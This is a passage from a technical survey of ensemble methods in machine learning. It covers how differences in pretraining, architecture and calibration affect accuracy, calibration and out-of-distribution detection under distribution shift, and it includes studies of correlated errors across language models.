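| CLIP-L, zero-shot, averaged with ResNet-50 | 83.2% |
| CLIP-L with a linear classifier fitted to ImageNet labels | 85.0% |
| The same, averaged with ResNet-50 | 85.4% |

Fitting a classifier to CLIP-L's features improves accuracy more than adding ResNet-50 does, and once the classifier is fitted, ResNet-50 adds only 0.4 points. The pattern is the same for ALIGN, which reaches 83.4% when used zero-shot with ResNet-50 and 84.7% alone with a fitted classifier. So ResNet-50 probably helps the zero-shot models largely by supplying ImageNet's labelling conventions, although part of the drop in its contribution occurs because it is nine points weaker than the fitted CLIP-L. Still, a pair like this is unlikely to add seven points when labels are available for fitting a classifier. Every pair in the main comparison includes a ResNet-50,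 so it doesn't show how much CLIP and ALIGN would gain from each other.

### Fine-tuning from several pretrained experts

In practice, most ensemble members are fine-tuned on the same labels, which could erase some of the differences between their backbones. In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) built ensembles by fine-tuning different pretrained models on tasks with only 1,000 labelled images.

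Their pool contained two kinds of ResNet. Fifteen "generalists" trained on all of JFT-300M, Google's collection of about 300 million labelled images, each from different initial weights. To make 244 "experts", Mustafa and colleagues took a generalist and trained it for two more passes over one branch of the collection's class hierarchy. For each new task they then chose members as follows:

1. Run the task's labelled images through every backbone. Classify each image by its nearest neighbours among the other images, as measured in that backbone's features, and keep the 15 backbones with the highest accuracy.
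2. Fine-tune each of the 15 with four combinations of learning rate and training length, which gives 60 networks.
3. Build an ensemble of up to 15 networks by greedy selection on validation NLL.

The first step saves a lot of training because it needs no fine-tuning, and it keeps unsuitable backbones out of the ensemble. Ensembles of randomly chosen backbones did worse.

The tasks ranged from recognising flowers to grading eye disease and estimating distances in synthetic scenes. These are the mean accuracies over 19 of them, all with ResNet-50 members:

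| Source of difference between members | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (a single generalist) | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuning seed | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuning hyperparameters | 75.6% |
| Pretraining seed (generalists only) | 76.5% |
| Pretraining data (experts only) | 76.4% |
| Generalists and experts together | 76.8% |
| Generalists and experts, with varied augmentation | 77.6% |

Different pretraining adds about one point over the hyperparameter ensemble, which is the fairest comparison because the members with different pretraining also vary in learning rate and training length. On average, experts, whose backbones had specialised in different data, did no better or worse than generalists, whose backbones had only started pretraining from different initial weights. Experts did better on ordinary photographs, for which the pool had relevant specialists, and generalists did better on the synthetic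 and medical tasks. These results fit the reward-model experiment described earlier, where separate pretraining runs with the same recipe produced much more diversity than separate fine-tuning runs.

To test performance under distribution shift, Mustafa and colleagues switched from small tasks to the full ImageNet dataset, fine-tuning on 96% of its training images and using the other 4% to choose ensemble members. The members of one ensemble were all fine-tuned from a single generalist with random hyperparameters, while those of the other were fine-tuned from experts. The test sets were ImageNet-C, Recht and colleagues' new photographs, ImageNet-A, cartoons and other artistic renderings, household objects from unusual viewpoints, and frames from two video collections.

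The expert ensemble was slightly more accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. On the shifted sets, it led by an average of 2.2 points and was clearly ahead on all but one. This is direct evidence that differences in pretraining can matter more under shift than on ordinary images, at least compared with differences in fine-tuning settings. The experts were also trained only briefly after branching off from a shared generalist model, so larger differences in pretraining might have helped more.

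The cause of the expert ensemble's lead is unclear because the shifted tests omit both the best single expert and an ensemble of generalists with different pretraining seeds, which had matched the experts on the small tasks. The nearest-neighbour step favours backbones whose features suit ImageNet, so some of the lead may come from individually better members. The results cover accuracy but not NLL or ECE.

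### Pools of backbones on unseen domains

Research on domain generalisation offers more evidence about natural shifts. Its datasets divide images of the same classes into domains. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and TerraIncognita has pictures from wildlife cameras at four locations. Researchers train on all but one domain, test on the remaining one, and repeat this for each domain.

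In *ZooD*, Dong, Muhammad and colleagues (2022) collected 35 backbones with varied architectures, objectives and pretraining data. To rank them without using the test domain, they held out one training domain at a time. They scored each backbone on how well a linear classifier fitted on the other domains predicted the held-out labels, and on how typical the held-out images' features were, given the features from the other domains. They then joined the features of the top three backbones and trained one linear classifier on the combined features, instead of averaging three sets of predictions.

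| Method | Mean accuracy on unseen domains, five datasets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one ResNet-50 | 63.3% |
| Top-ranked backbone | 69.1% |
| Top three backbones joined | 69.9% |
| Top three, without uninformative features | 71.0% |

Choosing a better backbone accounts for 5.8 of the 7.7 points between the first row and the last. Adding two more backbones contributes 0.8 points, and discarding features contributes the remaining 1.1. On PACS, the three joined backbones did slightly worse than the best one alone. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they do not control for the effect of better pretrained models.

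In *Domain Generalization using Pretrained Models without Fine-tuning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022) separated the two effects more cleanly by comparing two pools of backbones. The first held 15 backbones pretrained only on ImageNet, from small convolutional networks to large vision transformers, and the second added two CLIP models. They froze all the backbones and trained a linear layer to map their outputs to the task's classes. For each image, a small matching network assigned a weight to each backbone, and the six with the highest weights made the prediction.

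| Mean accuracy on unseen domains | Best single backbone | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 15 ImageNet backbones | 62.7% | 69.4% |
| The same 15 and two CLIP models | 71.5% | 74.1% |

Combining models adds 6.7 points when only ImageNet backbones are available and 2.6 points when CLIP is available too. Allowing CLIP as the single backbone adds 8.8 points without an ensemble. Li and colleagues picked the best single backbone for each dataset by its test accuracy, which nobody could do in practice, so the table, if anything, understates the benefit of combining.

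The gain from combining backbones differs widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On PACS, the best single backbone reaches 95.4% and the ensemble 96.1%, so one robust backbone is nearly as accurate as the ensemble. On the wildlife pictures of TerraIncognita, the best single backbone reaches 49.2% and the ensemble 56.8%, with or without CLIP in the pool, so the whole gain comes from combining. The matching network also weighted the backbones differently at different camera locations. One CLIP model had the largest total weight at two locations and ranked twelfth of 17 at another.

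A likely explanation is that CLIP was trained on web images, which include many sketches and cartoons, so such pictures are less unusual for it than for a network trained only on ImageNet. Blurry night-time pictures from wildlife cameras are probably hard for every backbone in the pool, but in different ways.

The ensemble's success depends on how it weights its models. When Li and colleagues equally averaged randomly chosen backbones from a pool that included some very weak networks, accuracy fell to 46.0%, far below the best single backbone. A later version of the work, *SIMPLE* (2023), compares 283 pretrained models and finds none that is best on every shift. It also reports that making the pool more diverse matters more than making it larger.

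Weak backbones can also contribute without making any predictions. *Explore and Exploit the Diverse Knowledge in Model Zoo for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used the same 35 backbones as *ZooD*, but kept only the top-ranked one for the final classifier. During training, it added two others whose features changed badly between domains. To steer the classifier away from cues that fail in other domains, it penalised the classifier for depending on the first backbone's features and gave extra weight to examples that the second got wrong.

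This raised mean accuracy from 69.1% to 73.1%, with only one backbone to run at test time. Most of the increase comes from TerraIncognita, where accuracy rose from 37.3% to 53.0%. Some of that gain may not come from the helpers, because Chen, Hu and colleagues also used a more flexible classifier, and Dong and colleagues had already reached 52.6% there by fine-tuning the whole top-ranked backbone. On the other four datasets, accuracy with the helpers averages 78.2%, the same as with the three joined backbones and feature selection.

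### Do separately pretrained models still err differently?

The backbones in these pools date from 2022 or earlier. Large studies of newer language models have measured shared errors, which tests whether separate pretraining still produces different mistakes. These studies use standard sets of questions and claims and don't compare ordinary data with shifted data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, it measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

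| | 349 models | 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Observed agreement | 42% | 60% |
| Increase if both models come from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | – |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

Using models from different companies therefore reduces shared errors only a little, and on the second leaderboard a model's accuracy matters far more than which company made it. Two models there, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim, Garg and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

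Two models can agree above the random level without having learned the same thing, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and a few questions may have errors in their answer keys. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers all questions and takes probabilities into account. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. This is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. They average it over all questions to get the observed agreement, and then correct for the agreement expected from two independent models of the same quality:

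similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each give the right option a probability of 0.8 on average, and every question has four options. Independent models would agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, the similarity is 0.28, where 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. Unlike error inconsistency, this measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Like the other study, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

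Lower correlation does not always mean fewer shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 language models from five families on true and false claims. They read each model's verdict from its internal activations with a simple classifier. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, then

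share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered their correlation (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

A partner from another family can make errors less correlated but bring little benefit if it accepts more false claims. In an example with invented error rates, both models accept 20% of false claims, and lowering their error correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the partner from another family accepts 25% instead, the shared errors are 9.5%, and nearly all of the benefit is lost. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that a model's family is a poor basis for choosing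 a partner, since the share of false claims that both models accepted varied from 0.5% to 29% between pairs.

With three or more models, even exact knowledge of every pairwise correlation is not enough to predict how an ensemble will do. Take four questions and three models, each wrong on two of them:

| | Model A wrong on | Model B wrong on | Model C wrong on | Questions all three get wrong | Questions the majority gets right |
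|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Second case | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | None | 1 of 4 |

Every pair of models has an error correlation of zero in both cases. In the first case, there is one question that all three models get wrong, while in the second, at least one model is right on every question. A majority vote still does better in the first case, because two models are usually wrong together in the second.

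Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often whole pools of models fail at once. If all the models are wrong on the same share β of the questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be more accurate than 1 − β. This limit applies to majority votes and to "routers", which send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. On competition mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of questions, whereas the pairwise correlations alone would predict about 2%. The excess rests on 17 questions, so its size is uncertain.

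Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different providers than between models from the same provider. In a pool of 15 models tested on a mixture of subjects, the average error correlation was 0.53 within provider families and 0.46 between them. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Some useful differences remain, but they are hard to exploit. On the harder set, the best single model answered 85% of the questions correctly, and at least one of the 15 models was right on 97%. On the mixed set, these figures were 92.3% and 96.7%. Chen trained or prompted four routers on the mixed set, and the best of them beat the best single model by half a point on held-out test questions, which was too little to distinguish from zero. However, when the members were matched in quality, a diverse ensemble beat one whose members made similar errors.

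## When does averaging different members improve calibration?

Averaging improves calibration when the members are overconfident and worsens it when they are already calibrated or underconfident, because it lowers confidence wherever members disagree. Networks are often overconfident on shifted images, so averaging usually helps there. But confidence falls further when members differ more, so a single extra parameter might remove part of any difference in ECE between two ensembles.

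### How averaging lowers confidence

Suppose three members face a two-class problem and give the first class probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. All three are confident, since the third gives the second class 0.90. Their average gives the first class only 0.67. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the first class is correct on images that get these predictions:

| First class is correct on | Confidence minus accuracy, first member | Confidence minus accuracy, ensemble | NLL, first member | NLL, ensemble |
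|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of such images | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.08 | 0.65 |
| 94% of such images | 0.01 | −0.27 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

The first row could describe foggy photographs and the second clean ones. In both, the ensemble predicts the same class as the first member and differs only in confidence. In the second row, averaging has made a good probability worse. The ensemble's NLL is still below the members' average of 0.88, as the Jensen gap guarantees.

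Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, show that an ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. Each member gives its own top class at least as much probability as it gives the class the ensemble predicts, so the average probability of the ensemble's class cannot exceed the members' average confidence. Suppose every member is right on 80% of images and has a mean confidence of 0.80. The ensemble's mean confidence is then at most 0.80, so if averaging raises accuracy to 85%, the ensemble must be underconfident by at least five points. An ensemble of calibrated members can stay calibrated only if it is no more accurate than they are on average.

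Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, work out how much confidence is lost. For two classes, let p be the predicted probability of the first class, and let y be 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. They define

deviation from calibration = mean of [(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

This is zero for a calibrated network, and overconfidence pushes it up while underconfidence pushes it down. For an equally weighted ensemble, their result simplifies to

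ensemble's deviation = members' average deviation − 2 × variance of the members' predictions

The variance counts twice because averaging lowers the squared error and raises p(1 − p), each by the amount of the variance. Disagreement therefore cannot improve the loss without also lowering confidence. Averaging members that barely disagree has little effect on either. Zamyatin and colleagues found only marginal improvements in calibration from BatchEnsemble, whose members were nearly identical.

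### Temperature scaling, before or after averaging

Temperature scaling divides a network's class scores by a constant T before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Practitioners usually choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on validation images.

With an ensemble, one can calibrate each member and then average, or average first and fit one temperature to the result. Rahaman and Thiery call the second option pool-then-calibrate. They compared the two with ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100:

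| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single network, calibrated | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of calibrated networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Pool-then-calibrate | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

Averaging improved calibration for the overconfident networks and made it much worse for the calibrated ones. Wu and Gales's bound explains most of this. The calibrated networks have a mean confidence near 71%, so their ensemble cannot be much more confident than that, yet it classifies 78.4% of images correctly.

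What the temperature is fitted to matters more than whether it is applied before or after averaging. Rahaman and Thiery also chose one shared temperature to minimise the ensemble's loss and applied it to every member before averaging. This did about as well as pool-then-calibrate. The chosen temperature left the members slightly overconfident, so their average was nearly calibrated.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) confirm this for seed ensembles on CIFAR-10 in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*. Calibrating members separately raised the ensemble's ECE, while a shared temperature lowered it. However, a shared temperature could raise the ECE of a small graph-classification network. Training showed a similar pattern. Larger ensembles usually did best with weaker weight decay, and early stopping based on the ensemble's validation loss, rather than each member's, led to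 longer training and better ensembles. Temperature scaling then added no significant benefit.

Members are not always overconfident on shifted images. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, an augmentation that blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. On CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, ECE was 0.066 for a single network and 0.151 for the ensemble. Pool-then-calibrate reduced the ensemble's ECE to 0.017. The noise was fairly mild, lowering a single network's accuracy by about seven points, and stronger noise might have made the networks overconfident.

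### Members with different confidence scales

Members that differ only in seed tend to be overconfident by similar amounts, so one shared temperature is enough to correct them. Networks with different architectures or pretraining may be overconfident by very different amounts, which can change the ensemble's predicted class as well as its confidence.

Suppose a robust model gives the correct class 0.70 and a standard model gives it 0.40. The average is 0.55, so the ensemble is right. If the standard model is overconfident and gives the correct class only 0.05, the average is 0.375 and the ensemble is wrong, although neither model's predicted class has changed. This is a good reason to adjust each model's confidence before averaging, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did with their pairs.

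Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, tested this on pairs of a standard and a robust model. In some pairs, for example, the standard model was a fully fine-tuned backbone and the robust one was the same backbone with only a new linear head. Kumar and colleagues chose a temperature for each model so that its mean confidence matched its accuracy on in-distribution validation data, and then averaged the two models' probabilities. They used no shifted data for this. The means over eleven natural shifts were:

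| | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated pair | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The pair beats each of its members on both in-distribution and shifted data. Kumar and colleagues also tested three datasets with artificial shifts. Across all fourteen datasets, calibrating the models before averaging raised accuracy on shifted data from 73.1% to 74.7%. The gain was much larger on DomainNet, where the models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, and calibration raised accuracy from 78.7% to 86.1%. Choosing the two models' weights by in-distribution accuracy did worse than equal weights, with a mean of 72.1% on shifted data, which is unsurprising because in-distribution data favour the standard model.

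On six of the datasets, Kumar and colleagues also gave pairs of the same type the same calibration:

| Members, all calibrated | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard models | 90.7% | 68.8% |
| Two robust models | 89.7% | 76.2% |
| One of each | 91.8% | 76.5% |

On shifted data, the mixed pair leads two robust models by only 0.3 points and trails them on three of the six datasets. Its main advantage is that it keeps the standard model's accuracy on ordinary data. Someone who cares only about shifted data could use two robust models and lose very little.

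Kumar and colleagues explain the gains with a simplified model in which the standard network relies on a cue that works only in the training distribution, and the two networks' outputs are independent given the label. If the cue is missing from the shifted images, the standard network's output doesn't strongly favor any class, so the robust network's output determines the ensemble's prediction. If the cue reverses, the standard network is confidently wrong, and the ensemble's accuracy falls between those of its members. This happened on the three artificial datasets, including one in which landbirds appear mostly against land in the training photographs and against water in the test photographs.

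Two models can be equally confident on ordinary data but not under shift. On satellite data from Africa, which the training set excluded, the robust model was about 5 points more accurate than the standard one but 6 points less confident. Averaging the two still did about as well as the robust model alone.

These results concern accuracy. Good probabilities probably also require a second temperature after averaging, since the average of two calibrated models tends to be underconfident. On CIFAR-100, Wu and Gales calibrated a ten-member ensemble of each of four architectures and combined the four ensembles with weights chosen by likelihood, which gave an ECE of 0.022. Applying another temperature to the combination lowered the ECE to 0.012.

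### Why ECE and NLL can disagree

ECE measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, while NLL also depends on how often a model is right and how well its confidence separates easy images from hard ones. In Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 experiment, averaging the calibrated networks raised ECE from 0.021 to 0.132 but lowered NLL from 1.07 to 0.859. Choosing by ECE alone would favor a single network over the ensemble, losing more than seven points of accuracy to avoid a calibration error that a single temperature parameter largely removes.

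Overconfidence on some images can also cancel underconfidence on others within a bin. Suppose a network assigns probability 0.8 to its predicted class on every image of a two-class problem, and is right on all of the easy half and 60% of the hard half. Its accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero. A second network with the same predicted classes assigns them probabilities of almost 1 on the easy images and 0.6 on the hard ones. Its ECE is also about zero, but its NLL is 0.34 instead of 0.50 because its confidence matches its accuracy on each half separately.

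ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and it can be substantially biased when the bins are fixed. For these reasons, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures. A small difference in ECE, like the one between hyper-deep and seed ensembles on CIFAR-10, is therefore weak evidence about which source of diversity is better.

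### When the temperature comes from clean images

A temperature fitted on clean images corrects the ensemble's calibration error on those images. Under shift, the error may be larger or in the opposite direction. Suppose an ensemble is right on 90% of clean images with a mean confidence of 0.85. The fitted temperature will be below 1, which raises confidence. If the same ensemble is right on 60% of foggy images with a mean confidence of 0.70, it is already overconfident there, and the temperature makes it more so. Ensembles with very diverse members are especially at risk because averaging is more likely to leave them underconfident on clean images.

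Studies of single networks have found this kind of reversal. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that post-training calibration helped recent image models on clean images and at corruption severities 1 and 2, but could make their calibration worse under severe shift. For Kumar and colleagues' standard models, calibrating on in-distribution data cut the ECE from 0.195 to 0.032 on wildlife photographs from new cameras, but raised it from 0.076 to 0.115 on portraits of people in hats when the models had been trained on people without hats.

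The result also depends on the metric. In the satellite-image experiments of *Beyond Accuracy*, temperature scaling made ECE worse from cloud severity 4 upwards but still improved NLL at severity 5. This is probably because NLL heavily penalizes a few very confident mistakes, so making those predictions less confident can improve it even when confidence matches accuracy less well overall.

An ensemble has information that a single temperature ignores, namely how much its members disagree on each image. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use it by fitting two constants. The first, c₁, is an ordinary temperature. The second, c₂, stretches or shrinks the members' differences from their mean score. If member m has scores f_m and the members' mean is f̄, its adjusted prediction is

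softmax( [f̄ + c₂ × (f_m − f̄)] / c₁ )

and the ensemble averages these predictions. Take two members, two classes, c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 2, and write each member's output as the difference between its two class scores:

| Members' score differences | Ensemble's confidence before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 4 and 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Averaging different members raises confidence where they agree and lowers it where they disagree, which no single temperature can do. If members disagree more on shifted images, averaging could correct underconfidence on clean images without adding to overconfidence on shifted ones.

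Heiss and colleagues applied the method to ensembles greedily selected from fine-tuned language models of five types, including BERT and T5. On most of twelve text-classification datasets, five members with two constants had a lower NLL than 50 members with one temperature. But their main experiments use ordinary test data, and the constants also come from ordinary data. No one has yet tested whether c₂ has the right size for a new shift.

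### Comparing sources of diversity after recalibration

A fair comparison of calibration would give every ensemble the same adjustment and then compare NLL and ECE on shifted data. The closest results each omit some part of this comparison.

After recalibration, Wu and Gales's mixture of four architectures reached an NLL of 0.570, compared with 0.612 for the best single-architecture ensemble, which used Wide ResNets. This suggests that varying the architecture does more than change how confident the predictions are. But the mixture had 40 networks while the Wide ResNet ensemble had ten, and the test images were not shifted.

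*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* uses shifted data, and its ensembles kept their advantage over individual models whether calibration came before or after averaging. Their ECE differed drastically in scale between networks trained from scratch and fine-tuned foundation models, so how the members were trained matters a good deal. The paper has no seed ensembles for comparison.

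*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) combines six models, including general and medical pretrained backbones. A simple average had the lowest ECE of all the methods, at 0.019, but no ensemble was significantly more accurate than the best single model. The models made largely the same errors, and any two of them agreed on at least 95% of the scans. Without a seed ensemble for comparison, we can't tell whether the calibration gain came from the variety of backbones or from averaging alone.

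### Known classes and unknown classes

Calibration on shifted images differs from detecting images of classes the network never learned. A photo of a dog in fog still has a correct label, so one can check whether predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. For an image of an unknown class, every class the network can predict is wrong, so the task is to flag the image. A detector only needs to give unknown images higher uncertainty scores than known ones, and the absolute size of the scores doesn't matter.

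Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested several such scores with five ResNet-50 networks that differed only in seed and had learned 200 ImageNet classes. One score was disagreement, measured as Zamyatin and colleagues did, by the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy. Another, called energy, is −log Σ exp(z), which uses the class scores z before the softmax. The table gives the percentage of unknown images that get through when the detector accepts 95% of known ones, so lower is better:

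| Uncertainty score | iNaturalist (nature photographs) | Textures | Mean of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 59.2 | 53.8 | 62.1 |
| Ensemble, disagreement only | 90.1 | 61.9 | 78.8 |
| Ensemble, average entropy | 52.3 | 48.0 | 57.5 |
| Ensemble, entropy of the average | 57.2 | 44.9 | 58.0 |
| Single network, energy | 46.2 | 32.7 | 47.7 |
| Ensemble, average energy | 40.1 | 27.1 | 43.4 |

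Disagreement between members does worse on its own than one network's entropy, because members that are each unsure cannot disagree much. Averaging still helps. Xia and Bouganis suggest that this is because each member acts as a detector with its own mistakes, and combining the detectors cancels some of those mistakes. Choosing a better score helped more than ensembling did. On average, one network's energy beat every entropy-based score from the ensemble.

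Recalibration probably does little to help detect unknown images. Rahaman and Thiery found that pool-then-calibrate widened the difference in median entropy between known and unknown images from 0.359 to 0.521. But a temperature rescales every prediction, so a wider gap need not mean that the two groups overlap less. In Heiss and colleagues' experiments, a single temperature did not change the measures that depend only on the ranking of predictions.

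## Does diversity that helps on the training distribution also help off it?

Diversity that helps on images from the training distribution usually helps on shifted images too, but often only by as much as the in-distribution gain predicts. In those cases, a single network with the same in-distribution accuracy as the ensemble would do about as well under shift. An ensemble can do better than that network when its members rely on different cues and the shift makes only some of those cues unreliable, but averaging their predictions doesn't help when they all rely on a single cue that the shift makes unreliable.

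### Effective robustness

Networks' accuracy on shifted data often rises with their in-distribution accuracy along a nearly straight line, so a more accurate network is expected to do better under shift even if it isn't unusually robust. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data lies above this line.

Suppose that single networks follow this line, in percentage points:

shifted accuracy = 1.1 × in-distribution accuracy − 20

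A network with 75% in-distribution accuracy should score 62.5% on the shifted data. If averaging several such networks raises in-distribution accuracy to 77%, the line predicts 64.7% on the shifted data. An ensemble that scores 64.7% has gained 2 points in distribution and 2.2 points under shift, but its effective robustness is zero because the line already predicts that score. If it scored 66.7%, its effective robustness would be 2 points.

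### Ensembles on the single-network line

The strongest evidence that ensembles have no effective robustness comes from a 2022 study by Abe and colleagues. They gathered 137 CIFAR-10 networks with 32 architectures, and 78 ImageNet networks, each with a different architecture. For the seed ensembles, they used ten CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet architectures with five seeds each, and averaged four of the five networks at a time. The shifted test sets were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 (Recht and colleagues' new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), CINIC-10, and corrupted images.

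The seed ensembles fell on the same line as single networks for classification error. NLL and the Brier score gave the same result, although the NLL trend was less straight. The fit was tightest on ImageNetV2, where a line explained over 98% of the variation in each of the three metrics, for single networks and ensembles alike. It was looser for the CIFAR-10 networks, at 85–90%. (The printed fits for CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10.1 are identical to the last digit, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.)

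ECE doesn't suit this test, because a network's ECE on ordinary images is a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted ones. Ensembles had somewhat better ECE than comparable single networks on CIFAR-10.1, but not clearly so on CINIC-10 or ImageNetV2. Severe corruption causes a similar problem, since some single networks strayed from the line at high severity on ImageNet-C. The ensembles were spread over much the same region, so they had no obvious advantage, though a small one would be hard to see.

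Abe and colleagues also tested heterogeneous ensembles. They sorted the networks into bins by in-distribution accuracy and drew the four members of each ensemble at random from one bin, so the members had similar accuracy but could differ in architecture and training method. These ensembles followed the same trend as the seed ensembles. So did substitutes for an ensemble that need less compute, such as dropout at test time.

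Such a test could still fail to detect a small amount of effective robustness. For the pair of ResNet-50 seeds in the previous section on pretraining, exactly one network was right on 8.5% of ImageNet images, and the average was right on 63% of those, a gain of 1.1 points. If shift raised the 8.5% to 12% and the average was still right on 63% of those images, the gain would be 1.6 points, while a line with a slope of 1.1 predicts 1.2. That difference of about a third of a point would be easy to miss on a scatter plot of hundreds of models.

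### Disagreement and the members' own uncertainty

A second test by Abe and colleagues concerns the idea that members disagree especially strongly on unfamiliar images, and that this disagreement warns of errors the members themselves don't expect. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as 1 − Σp², where the sum runs over the classes. This is zero when one class gets all the probability, and for an ensemble it splits exactly into two parts:

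ensemble's uncertainty = members' average uncertainty + variance of the members' predictions

In an example with two members and two classes, one member predicts (0.9, 0.1), with uncertainty 0.18, and the other predicts (0.5, 0.5), with uncertainty 0.50. Their average uncertainty is 0.34. The averaged prediction, (0.7, 0.3), has uncertainty 0.42, so the variance contributes the difference, 0.08.

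Abe and colleagues found that the variance between members' predictions was higher on shifted images, as Fort and colleagues had found with another measure. But when they compared ordinary and shifted images on which the members were equally unsure on average, the variance was nearly the same, differing by about 1% in their main examples. A few ensembles showed much more variance on particular corruptions, but not consistently across architectures. Variance therefore rises under shift mainly because individual members are unsure about more images.

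The result could have been different. For comparison, a Gaussian process, which allows exact Bayesian inference, was fitted to a small regression problem. Its equivalent of disagreement was much higher away from the training data, even at the same level of noise in the data.

### One larger network

The third test compares an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single WideResNet that is about as accurate as the ensemble. The WideResNet has the same depth as a ResNet-18 but is wider.

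| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-18 networks | 94.3% | 86.1% |
| One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.3% | 86.3% |

The ensemble and the wide network also tend to improve on the same images. For each image, Abe and colleagues measured how much the Brier score fell when they replaced one ResNet-18 with the ensemble or with the wide network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. The correlations were about as high between two ensembles of similar accuracy, or between two single networks.

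Ensembles still beat their individual members under shift, and Abe and colleagues recommend them as a dependable, if compute-intensive, way to improve a network. Finding a single network that matches an ensemble isn't always easy. But the results count against the belief that disagreement between members gives protection under shift that a better single network would lack.

### Members that rely on different cues

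The opposing argument starts from the cues that networks learn. Some cues, such as an animal's shape, identify the class everywhere, while spurious cues, such as the background, correlate with the class only in the training data. A network that relies on a spurious cue can be perfect in-distribution and fail elsewhere.

In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue that averaging helps when the members rely on different spurious cues. In their example, the training photographs show brown camels on sand, spotted cows on grass and black dogs on the floor. One network learns shape and background, and another learns shape and fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass.

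| | Dog | Cow | Camel | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | Cow |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | Camel |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Dog |

Both networks misclassify the dog, but their average is right because both respond to its shape and each is misled towards a different wrong class. This can't happen with two classes, since two wrong networks would both predict the same class. It is rare enough on ordinary ImageNet images to be left out of the earlier formula for a pair's accuracy, but shift can make it more common.

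The gain from combining two members depends on how many cues they share. In a simplified model by Lin and colleagues, each cue counts as one vote for a class. A reliable cue always indicates the true class. A spurious cue does so on the training distribution, but under shift it has probability p of indicating a class picked uniformly from all the classes. With three classes and p = 0.9, a spurious cue under shift indicates the true class 40% of the time and each wrong class 30%.

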